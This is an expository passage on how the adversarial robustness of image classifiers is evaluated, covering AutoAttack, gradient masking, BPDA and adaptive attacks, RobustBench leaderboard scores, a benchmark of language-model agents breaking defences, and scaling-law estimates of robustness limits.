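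On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks roughly agree, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, breaks almost no additional images. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB breaks no images, and only Square gets near the combined figure of 18.5% accuracy. That figure was still too high, because accuracy fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein gave Square 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 of the images. Across all 49 deterministic networks, targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack, never trailing the best one by more than 12 points, while cross-entropy trailed by as much as 89.

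The last column counts an image as correct only if it survives every attack. Suppose 60 of 100 images survive attack A, 62 survive attack B, and 55 survive both. The robust accuracy to report is 55%, because an image counts as robust only if no allowed change causes an error, and the attacks found such a change for 45 images. Reporting 60%, the result of the better attack, would ignore the 5 images that only B broke. The same rule applies to restarts and target classes. It must be changed for random classifiers, which may misclassify any image once by chance. For such classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and, for each image, kept the adversarial example that fooled the classifier most often in five runs.

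The full set uses at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image. Each Auto-PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, and FAB is slower. The evaluator can drop an image as soon as one attack succeeds on it, so weak networks take less computation to test, and the robust networks that people most want to measure take the most.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 networks from 35 recent papers. Of the 49 networks without a random component, all but one had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than in the original paper, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and one MNIST network from 64.25% to zero. Several defences whose papers claimed record robustness were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which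 scored 44.0% under AutoAttack.

Some of the original papers measured accuracy on only part of the test set, so small differences mean little, but this can't explain drops of 30 points. The sample also leaves out defences whose creators didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code.

AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. One MNIST network in the sample had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its own paper had reported 96.38% under attack. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, which is at most 0.64 points above the true value.

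### Minimum-norm attacks and the curve of accuracy against budget

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, and the size of that change is the image's distance. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 brightness levels, where 0 means the classifier was already wrong on the original image. Accuracy is then 80% at a budget of zero, 60% at two levels, 40% at four and 20% at eight. One run of the attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. An evaluator can get the same curve from PGD by running it repeatedly at different budgets to find the smallest one that works for each image.

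The curve is more informative than any single point on it, for comparing attacks as well as classifiers. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that an attack can do well at one budget and poorly at others, so a ranking at 8/255 may not hold at 4/255. They also note that some papers report success at a fixed budget and others report the median distance, so their results can't be compared directly.

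### How good are the attacks themselves?

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, turned the curve into a score for attacks. They first combine all the attacks they tested by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of them found. This gives the lowest known curve. With ρ for the classifier's clean accuracy, ε₀ for the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero, A for the area under an attack's own curve up to ε₀ and A* for the area under the lowest curve, the attack's optimality is

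$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the lowest curve reaches zero at 10 brightness levels, so ρε₀ is 9. If the area under the lowest curve is 3 and the area under the attack's curve is 4.2, optimality is (9 − 4.2)/(9 − 3), or 80%. An attack that always matches the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

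Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on ImageNet networks. They took the code from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors, kept the default settings where they could, and stopped each attack after 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% and its targeted version scored 97.6%. The gradient-sign attack, allowed to search over budgets, scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, which supports the practice of combining several. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

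The same attack could score very differently depending on whose code ran it. For ℓ∞ changes on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97.0% in one library, which used the DLR loss by default, and 39.1% in its inventors' own code, which used cross-entropy. For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, the inventors' version scored 90.9% and another library's scored 26%, because that library used five starting points by default instead of one, and the extra runs used up the allowance before the search reached small budgets. Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashed, in one case whenever some images were still correctly classified after the attack's first stage.

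The 26% is partly due to the 2,000-pass limit. With no limit and a single budget, additional restarts can't make an attack weaker. The score is also relative to the best attack tested, not the true worst case. On a network that defeats all 102 implementations in the same way, an attack could score close to 100% and still miss most of the adversarial examples.

### Reading the path of an attack

PGD alters an image in steps, and some researchers have studied the intermediate images to learn more about a network than a single accuracy figure can show. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. He trained one small network normally and two adversarially, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, then recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

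| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The loss rose similarly on both adversarially trained networks, ending at averages of 0.39 and 0.44, although their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't measure robustness, and that the number of steps before an image first fails distinguishes the networks better.

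His comparison is weaker than it sounds. He recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have nearly the same accuracy, so one would expect similar curves. The failure times also come from this smaller budget, where the networks still correctly classify roughly 85% and 89% of the images they got right before the attack, which leaves little difference to measure. His result on gradient directions is more convincing. He measured how closely the gradient at one step lines up with the next, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Early in the attack, the network trained at 0.1 averaged 0.76, while the other averaged 0.20. Since their accuracy at that budget is almost equal, steady gradients are not a sign of robustness. All of these results come from one small architecture and one easy dataset.

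### Faster attacks

AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for a single short attack that does as well. One candidate uses a loss called MIFPE, designed to limit the rounding errors that stall attacks using cross-entropy. MIFPE divides all the scores by the gap between the two highest, treating that gap as a constant, and then applies cross-entropy. Scores of 12, 9 and 4 become 4, 3 and 1.33, and so do scores of 120, 90 and 40. The top two are always one point apart, so the probabilities can't round to zero at the starting image, however confident the network is.

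*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIFPE achieves results in 100 iterations comparable to AutoAttack's in 4,900. That would be 98% fewer iterations, but the 4,900 doesn't match the settings Croce and Hein published, which come to 1,900 gradient steps plus Square Attack's queries. The idea behind MIFPE's loss is sound and fits the evidence that cross-entropy's scaling problem accounts for much of PGD's weakness. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, where the gradient attacks roughly agree, a short attack with a good loss may well be enough to compare versions of a model during development.

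MIFPE is a riskier basis for a final figure, as Yu and colleagues' own experiments illustrate. They attacked a CIFAR-10 defence that gives every class a dummy twin, trains the network to send adversarial examples to the twin, and then counts the twin as the right answer. MIFPE was a weaker attack than plain PGD, leaving the defence's accuracy at 63.1% compared with 60.6%. AutoAttack reduced it to 56.8%, and an adaptive attack, designed for this particular defence, reduced it to 26.4%.

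## Finding out whether an attack has failed

An attack that fails on an image may have missed an adversarial example. A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Evaluators can't detect such misses from the accuracy figure, so they have to test the attack as well as the classifier.

### How defences spoil gradients

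*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask its gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step with no useful slope or because rounding errors corrupt the calculation. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues (2018), replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A value of 0.67 gives the same row, so this small change doesn't affect the output and gives the attack no slope to follow.

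Random gradients come from defences that behave differently each time they run. Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon et al., 2018) switches off a random selection of units in every layer, so the gradient for one selection can be a poor guide to the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run many rounds of computation before classifying the image. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the rounds together. If each of 100 rounds has a slope of 0.8, the gradient shrinks to about 2 × 10^-10 of its original size, and if each has a slope of 1.25, it grows by a factor of about 5 billion.

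### Recovering a usable gradient

For a step with no useful slope, Athalye and colleagues run the defence unchanged in the forward direction but substitute a smooth function for that step during backpropagation. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Many defences clean up the image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f, and the cleaned image is close to the original. In that case, the attacker can pretend during backpropagation that g does nothing:

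$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Suppose g rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, and a pixel has the value 0.52. The rounded value is 0.5 and the true slope is zero. If raising the rounded value would increase the loss, BPDA gives a positive gradient, so the attacker increases the pixel. The first few small steps change nothing, but once the pixel passes 0.55 the rounded value jumps to 0.6 and the loss goes up. The gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The smooth function must be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attacks became much weaker or failed completely, because the attacker was then optimising against a different classifier from the real one.

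For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over k draws of the randomness t:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Suppose the true average slope for one pixel is 1, but single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. One draw has the right sign 58% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the right sign 98% of the time. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step against stochastic activation pruning, which its creators had tested with a single gradient step. Their attack reduced the defense's accuracy to zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

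They applied these methods to all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Some of the changes were very large:

| Defence | Accuracy in its own paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
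| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (Song and colleagues) | 46% | 9% |

Xie and colleagues had called it "computationally impossible" to attack their defence over many of its random choices at once. The two defences that withstood attack both used adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' network, and the other had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at half the usual perturbation budget.

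Gradient masking can also make adversarial training less effective. Under attack, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy, while a network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding kept only 30%. The encoding had masked the gradients, so the attack used in training produced weak examples.

### Tests of the attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into a checklist. They included each test because they knew of several flawed evaluations that it would have exposed, though they broke no defences in the paper itself. Most of the tests compare two attacks, one of which must be at least as strong as the other. If the supposedly weaker attack does better, the stronger one isn't working properly.

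The simplest test is to raise the budget until accuracy has to collapse. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, and accuracy should fall to zero. If accuracy instead levels off at 30%, the attack is failing, whatever the defence. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows.

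Another test is to double the number of steps. If accuracy falls noticeably, the attack hadn't converged. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defence took a million. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the attack worked, since an attack with no gradient to follow also gives the same result after 100 steps as after 200. Comparing the multi-step attack with a single-step one also helps. If the single step lowers accuracy more, the multi-step search is probably getting stuck.

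White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because an attacker who has the weights can do everything an attacker without them can. If a gradient-free search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the gradients are probably masked. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this image by image, since similar averages can hide many images that only the gradient-free attack breaks. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images, which should find nothing that the gradient attack missed. These comparisons are less useful for randomised defences, because gradient-free attacks were weak against them in 2019. For those defences, the evaluator can fix the randomness to a single draw and check that the attack then succeeds.

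Adversarial examples made on another network should likewise do less damage than a direct attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this test in its creators' own results, with 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. The other network should be as similar to the target as possible, and if a defence adds layers to an existing network, that network is a natural choice. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

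The tests can expose a bad attack, but passing them doesn't prove that the attack is good. A defence can therefore pass every test and still be worthless, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. They add that some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues', don't meet every item on the list.

### Four corrected scores on RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack. For most entries the two differ by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point. The table below shows the four largest gaps as of April 2026, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or very close to it. The last column gives the best-known accuracy of the network that the defence modifies.

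| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural-ODE defence | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | n/a |

MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by flattening small variations in its internal values around their averages, which leaves the flattened regions with zero gradient. Auto-PGD, with a smooth substitute for the flattening step on the backward pass, lowered the two scores by 2.18 and 3.14 points.

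The neural-ODE defence, which adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation, failed the transfer test. Examples that Auto-PGD made on the original network, combined with AutoAttack's own, cut the defence's accuracy by 7.08 points.

Under AutoAttack alone, all three modifications seemed to make the original networks more robust, by 1.57, 1.01 and 4.70 points, and a developer who relied on that result would have adopted them. Under the better attacks, all three modified networks score below the originals. The comparison isn't quite even, because the modified networks were tested with extra attacks that the originals may not have been, and a gap of 0.61 points is only 61 of the 10,000 test images. But the claimed improvements have disappeared.

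The k-winners-take-all defence (Xiao and colleagues, 2020) masks its gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which values are kept and abruptly change the output. The 7.40% figure comes from one run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack.

RobustBench flags entries for which AutoAttack's figure may be unreliable. It flags the neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all entries but neither MeanSparse entry, so a missing flag doesn't prove that the figure is reliable.

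### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether this had made evaluations reliable, they selected 13 recent defences, based on varied ideas, from three leading conferences and reported the results for all of them. They circumvented all 13 using only well-known techniques. The defences' creators agreed that the attacks worked in every case but one, in which Tramèr and colleagues got no reply to their first message.

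Many of the original adaptive attacks reused a method that had broken an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler. One defence passed its scores through an exponential and then a logarithm. Mathematically the two cancel out, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable, and removing both operations broke the defence.

The paper that proposed the k-winners-take-all defence claimed 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained network, after attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss jump up and down instead of rising. They then plotted the loss close to a test image and found flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps. The gradient at a point describes only the plateau containing that point, so they estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood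 from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Repeating this for 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

In other cases, the gradients were usable but the attack maximised the wrong objective. Roth and colleagues (2019) built a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the network's scores change in an unusual way. They reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Such a detector easily catches ordinary attacks because PGD produces examples on which the network is abnormally confident, and minimum-norm attacks produce examples so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the label.

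Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an unaltered image of another class and changed the input until the network's scores for the two matched. The network misclassified every changed input, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise while matching the scores, the detector caught none.

The evaluation of the dummy-class defence that Yu and colleagues attacked in 2026 has a similar weakness. A standard attack only pushes the image away from the real class, and the network has learned to assign such images to that class's dummy twin, which counts as a right answer. The attack can therefore reach a very high loss without causing an error. More steps and restarts would not have closed the gap between AutoAttack's 56.8% and the adaptive attack's 26.4%, because the loss didn't measure success. Tramèr and colleagues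 call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations used inconsistent losses.

Evaluators also have to allow for chance errors when a defence is random. Tramèr and colleagues found that a classifier by Li and colleagues (2019) mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time because its internal random draws varied. If the chance of an error is 7% per attempt, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 50 times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues ruled out chance successes by counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The defence that randomly resizes and pads images still had 0% accuracy under this rule.

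The ideas behind the 13 defences could still be useful despite these results. Tramèr and colleagues set out to test the evaluations, and they accept that some version of a technique might help. But they argue that most of the defences add nothing to the robustness of a baseline model.

### Purification defences

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the image. They are hard to evaluate because they often mask gradients in several ways at once. PixelDefend, in the table of 2018 results above, uses a model of natural images to search near the input for a more probable image. Its creators thought that attacking the whole system was impractical because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by treating the purifier, during backpropagation, as if it returned the image unchanged. Adding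 PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues (2018), purifies an image of a handwritten digit by replacing it with the nearest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect purifier would leave these images unchanged, so the defence would not protect against them even if it worked as intended. The actual purifier was imprecise and altered many of them by accident. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, so the defence counts as only partly broken. The remaining 55% is an upper bound on its robustness and depends on the purifier's errors.

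Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and remove it again over many small steps. Because this process is random and very long, a proper attack has to average many gradients, each of which takes a lot of computation. An evaluator who reduces the computation by using few random samples or a crude shortcut will tend to overstate robustness. *DiffHammer* (2024), which Talluri cites, re-examines these defences. Athalye and colleagues point out that taking ten times longer to attack does not make a defence more robust.

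### Automating the evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. But skilled evaluators are scarce. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers that proposed new defences, only one re-evaluated old ones.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within a fixed limit. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half the accuracy on the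 clean ones.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that had to run the defence, then make it differentiable, then try a one-step attack, and finally extend that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations.

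| Stage completed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Real implementations, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Ran the defence in a usable form | 31 |
| Made it differentiable | 22 |
| One-step attack worked | 13 |
| Multi-step attack worked | 11 |

In 20 of the 40 failures, the agent couldn't get the defence running in a usable form, and in another 9 it couldn't make the defence differentiable. The 21% therefore reflects difficulty with research code as well as with adversarial examples. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. The later failures are more relevant to gradient masking. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable defence's gradient with a made-up one that gave the attack no useful direction. When a multi-step attack got stuck on masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it the published attack on the same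 defence didn't help much.

The ICML 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the exercises, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

No agent could break 100% of the defences if some of them are robust. The benchmark deliberately includes one or a few adversarially trained defences, and the best RobustBench networks keep well over half of their clean accuracy under every known attack. The threshold is too lenient for a final evaluation. An agent that cuts a defence's accuracy from 90% to 44% has broken it by the benchmark's rule, even if a better attack would have reached zero. The results therefore measure whether agents can expose a bad defence, which is easier than finding a tight upper bound on the accuracy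 of a good one.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluation is getting harder as researchers turn from classifiers to large language models. To attack an image classifier, the evaluator mainly has to ensure that the gradient is smooth and leads to adversarial examples. Text is made of separate symbols, so gradients help much less, and people still find better attacks by hand than automated searches do. Researchers also rarely limit how much of the text an attacker may change, and they often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful.

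Several of the tests in the checklist don't carry over to this setting. An evaluator can't raise the budget when there isn't one, or compare white-box and black-box attacks on a company's model without access to its weights. Companies may also update a model without announcing it, so a second team can't be sure it is testing the same system.

For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrow, precisely defined problems on which researchers can measure progress. They acknowledge the opposing view that small pixel changes were always a toy problem and that the field is finally working on real ones, but reply that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

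## Reading the benchmark scores for image classifiers

Each team that publishes a defence chooses its own attacks, so the robust accuracies in different papers aren't comparable. RobustBench runs the same test on every classifier, and researchers usually measure progress by its scores.

### What RobustBench admits and reports

Croce and colleagues admit to their benchmark only classifiers that a standard attack can test fairly. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and classify images without running an optimisation loop. In their view, defences that break these rules mostly make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. An evaluator can still attack such defences with BPDA or averaged gradients, but no standard version of those attacks works reliably across defences. The rules exclude many purification defences,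 and Croce and colleagues concede that this could bias the ranking. The benchmark still includes some defences that mask gradients, such as k-winners-take-all.

The RobustBench team itself runs AutoAttack on each model and lists the result beside the model's best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation. AutoAttack's code flags unreliable results, and the team then tries adaptive attacks on the flagged models and invites outsiders to do the same. The flag is "unknown" for 32 of the 99 rows in the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and most of those 32 are older models.

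Readers should compare models by the best-known column. Where it matches the AutoAttack column, this may only mean that nobody has tried another attack.

### CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74%

Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on RobustBench at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Carmon and colleagues raised the record to 59.53% in 2019, Gowal and colleagues to 65.87% in 2020, and Wang and colleagues to 70.69% in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71%, which was still first in April 2026. This may be partly due to a lack of new entries, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most recent model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

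Much of the early progress came from better training methods. Mądry and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10, a convolutional network with 34 layers that are 10 times the standard width. On this architecture, without extra training images, the record rose from 44.04% to 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. No later entry of that kind has beaten 58.04%.

Most of the progress since then has come from training on more images. The next table compares versions of one larger architecture, WideResNet-70-16, including two by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). The extra photographs come from outside CIFAR-10, and the synthetic images come from generative models trained to imitate CIFAR-10.

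| Additional training images | Team | Clean accuracy | Best-known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | Rebuffi and colleagues | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Extra photographs | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million synthetic | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Extra photographs | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.56% |
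| 50 million synthetic | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The teams also used different training recipes, so only comparisons within one paper are reasonably fair. In Gowal and colleagues' 2020 paper, the extra photographs added 8.7 points. The quality of synthetic images seems to matter as well as their number, since Wang and colleagues used a better generator and scored 4.6 points higher than the 2021 network with half as many images.

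Larger networks help mainly when there is enough data. Rebuffi and colleagues trained on a million synthetic images and scored 56.66% with a small 18-layer network, 60.73% with a WideResNet-28-10, 64.20% with a WideResNet-70-16 and 64.58% with a WideResNet-106-16. Without extra images, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.3 points from switching from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16. Changes to the network's design have helped less. Peng and colleagues (2023) modified the WideResNet-70-16 and scored 71.07%, 0.4 points more than Wang and colleagues scored with the same number of synthetic images.

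### CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a higher claim

CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but 100 classes. Under the strongest known attack on each model, the highest RobustBench score at 8/255 is 42.66%, from a WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million synthetic images. The same architecture scores 30.03% without additional images. MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score, 44.78%, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 42.25%.

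On ImageNet at 4/255, the top AutoAttack score Bunzel lists is 62.12%, for MeanSparse applied to Swin-L, a transformer. MeanSparse's AutoAttack scores were too high on both CIFAR datasets, so this one may be too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L and 60.1% for a ConvNeXt-L, but they tested on 1,000 images, which is too few to rank the two. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget, so a higher score on ImageNet than on CIFAR doesn't mean a classifier is more robust.

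At least one paper claims scores above the leaderboard records. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 conference paper) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and neither result is in the April 2026 copies of the leaderboards. The figures are plausible because the models are ordinary vision transformers with adversarial training, which have no obvious mechanism for masking gradients, but nobody has confirmed the results on RobustBench.

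Wu and colleagues present the CIFAR-10 result as a 3.9-point improvement, but they compare it with Peng and colleagues' 71.07%. The lead over Bartoldson and colleagues' network is 1.3 points. Nor does most of the improvement come from the change of architecture:

- A medium-sized transformer trained for 2,000 epochs (passes through the equivalent of the training set) scored 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16 with three times as many weights.
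- A larger transformer, trained equally long, scored 72.17%.
- Training the larger transformer for 10,000 epochs gave the final 74.97%.

Training data had an even larger effect. In a shorter experiment with the medium-sized transformer, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.9% with only real CIFAR-10 images to 73.8% when 90% of the training images were synthetic.

### A scaling law for robustness

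Bartoldson and colleagues used 238 training runs to try to estimate how much the scores would rise with more data and larger models. For the main experiments, they adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images, where 0 would be a perfect match. The settings had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65.

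They then fitted formulas that predict a network's test loss, which combines its errors on clean and attacked images. With N for the number of weights, D for the number of training images and q for the FID, one of the fits is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Neither affects the third term, which only better images can reduce. A separate fit converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

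$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

Take the record network, which has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.65. The three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. They add up to a loss of 0.70 and a predicted accuracy of about 74%, close to the 73.71% that the network scored under AutoAttack. (The PGD figures tend to be about a point higher than AutoAttack's.)

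With unlimited weights and unlimited images of the same quality, only the third term, 0.56, would remain, and accuracy would be about 84%. With perfect synthetic images, that term would fall to 0.48 and accuracy would level off at about 90%, the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues predict. Progress would be slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first two terms takes about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images, or roughly 370 times the compute. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors. The record network took a little over 10^21 operations.

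According to the formulas, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images for their compute. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same compute on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained it on more images, and scored 71.59% instead of 70.69%. The formula above also predicted losses well for two image generators that they had left out of the fit.

The plateau is much less certain than these predictions, because it lies 16 points above the best network they trained. Another formula that fits the data has a final term of 0.52, which lowers the plateau to about 87% by the same conversion. All the networks were WideResNets with nearly the same training recipe, so a different architecture or training method could have a different limit. If its score holds up, Wu and colleagues' transformer does slightly better than the formula predicts for a WideResNet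 of similar size and training length.

### When the perturbation changes the right answer

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some perturbations within the budget change the true label, contrary to the benchmark's assumption. If an attacker can alter an image of a horse so that people see a dog, the benchmark still counts "dog" as a wrong answer.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled every attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the attacked images as a fourth participant.

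On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, or about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label.

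Those 280 images are good evidence that attacks at 8/255 sometimes change the class people see. Three people are enough to show that such images exist, especially when their answers match the network's. Gaziv and colleagues (2023), cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet pictures also fool people, and more easily when the attacked network is robust.

The study is much weaker evidence for a human limit of 90%:

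- The participants never saw the 7,371 images that the network got right. Any mistakes on those would lower the figure.
- Some errors had nothing to do with the attack. The network's clean accuracy of 93.68% means that it got about 632 images wrong before anyone altered them. People's accuracy on the 2,629 images was 25% lower after the attack than before. If that means percentage points, they also mislabelled about one in nine of the originals.
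- The attack targeted the network. Perturbations designed to fool people could reduce human accuracy further, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge.
- The participants were colleagues who knew the dataset and the purpose of the study, so they may not be typical.

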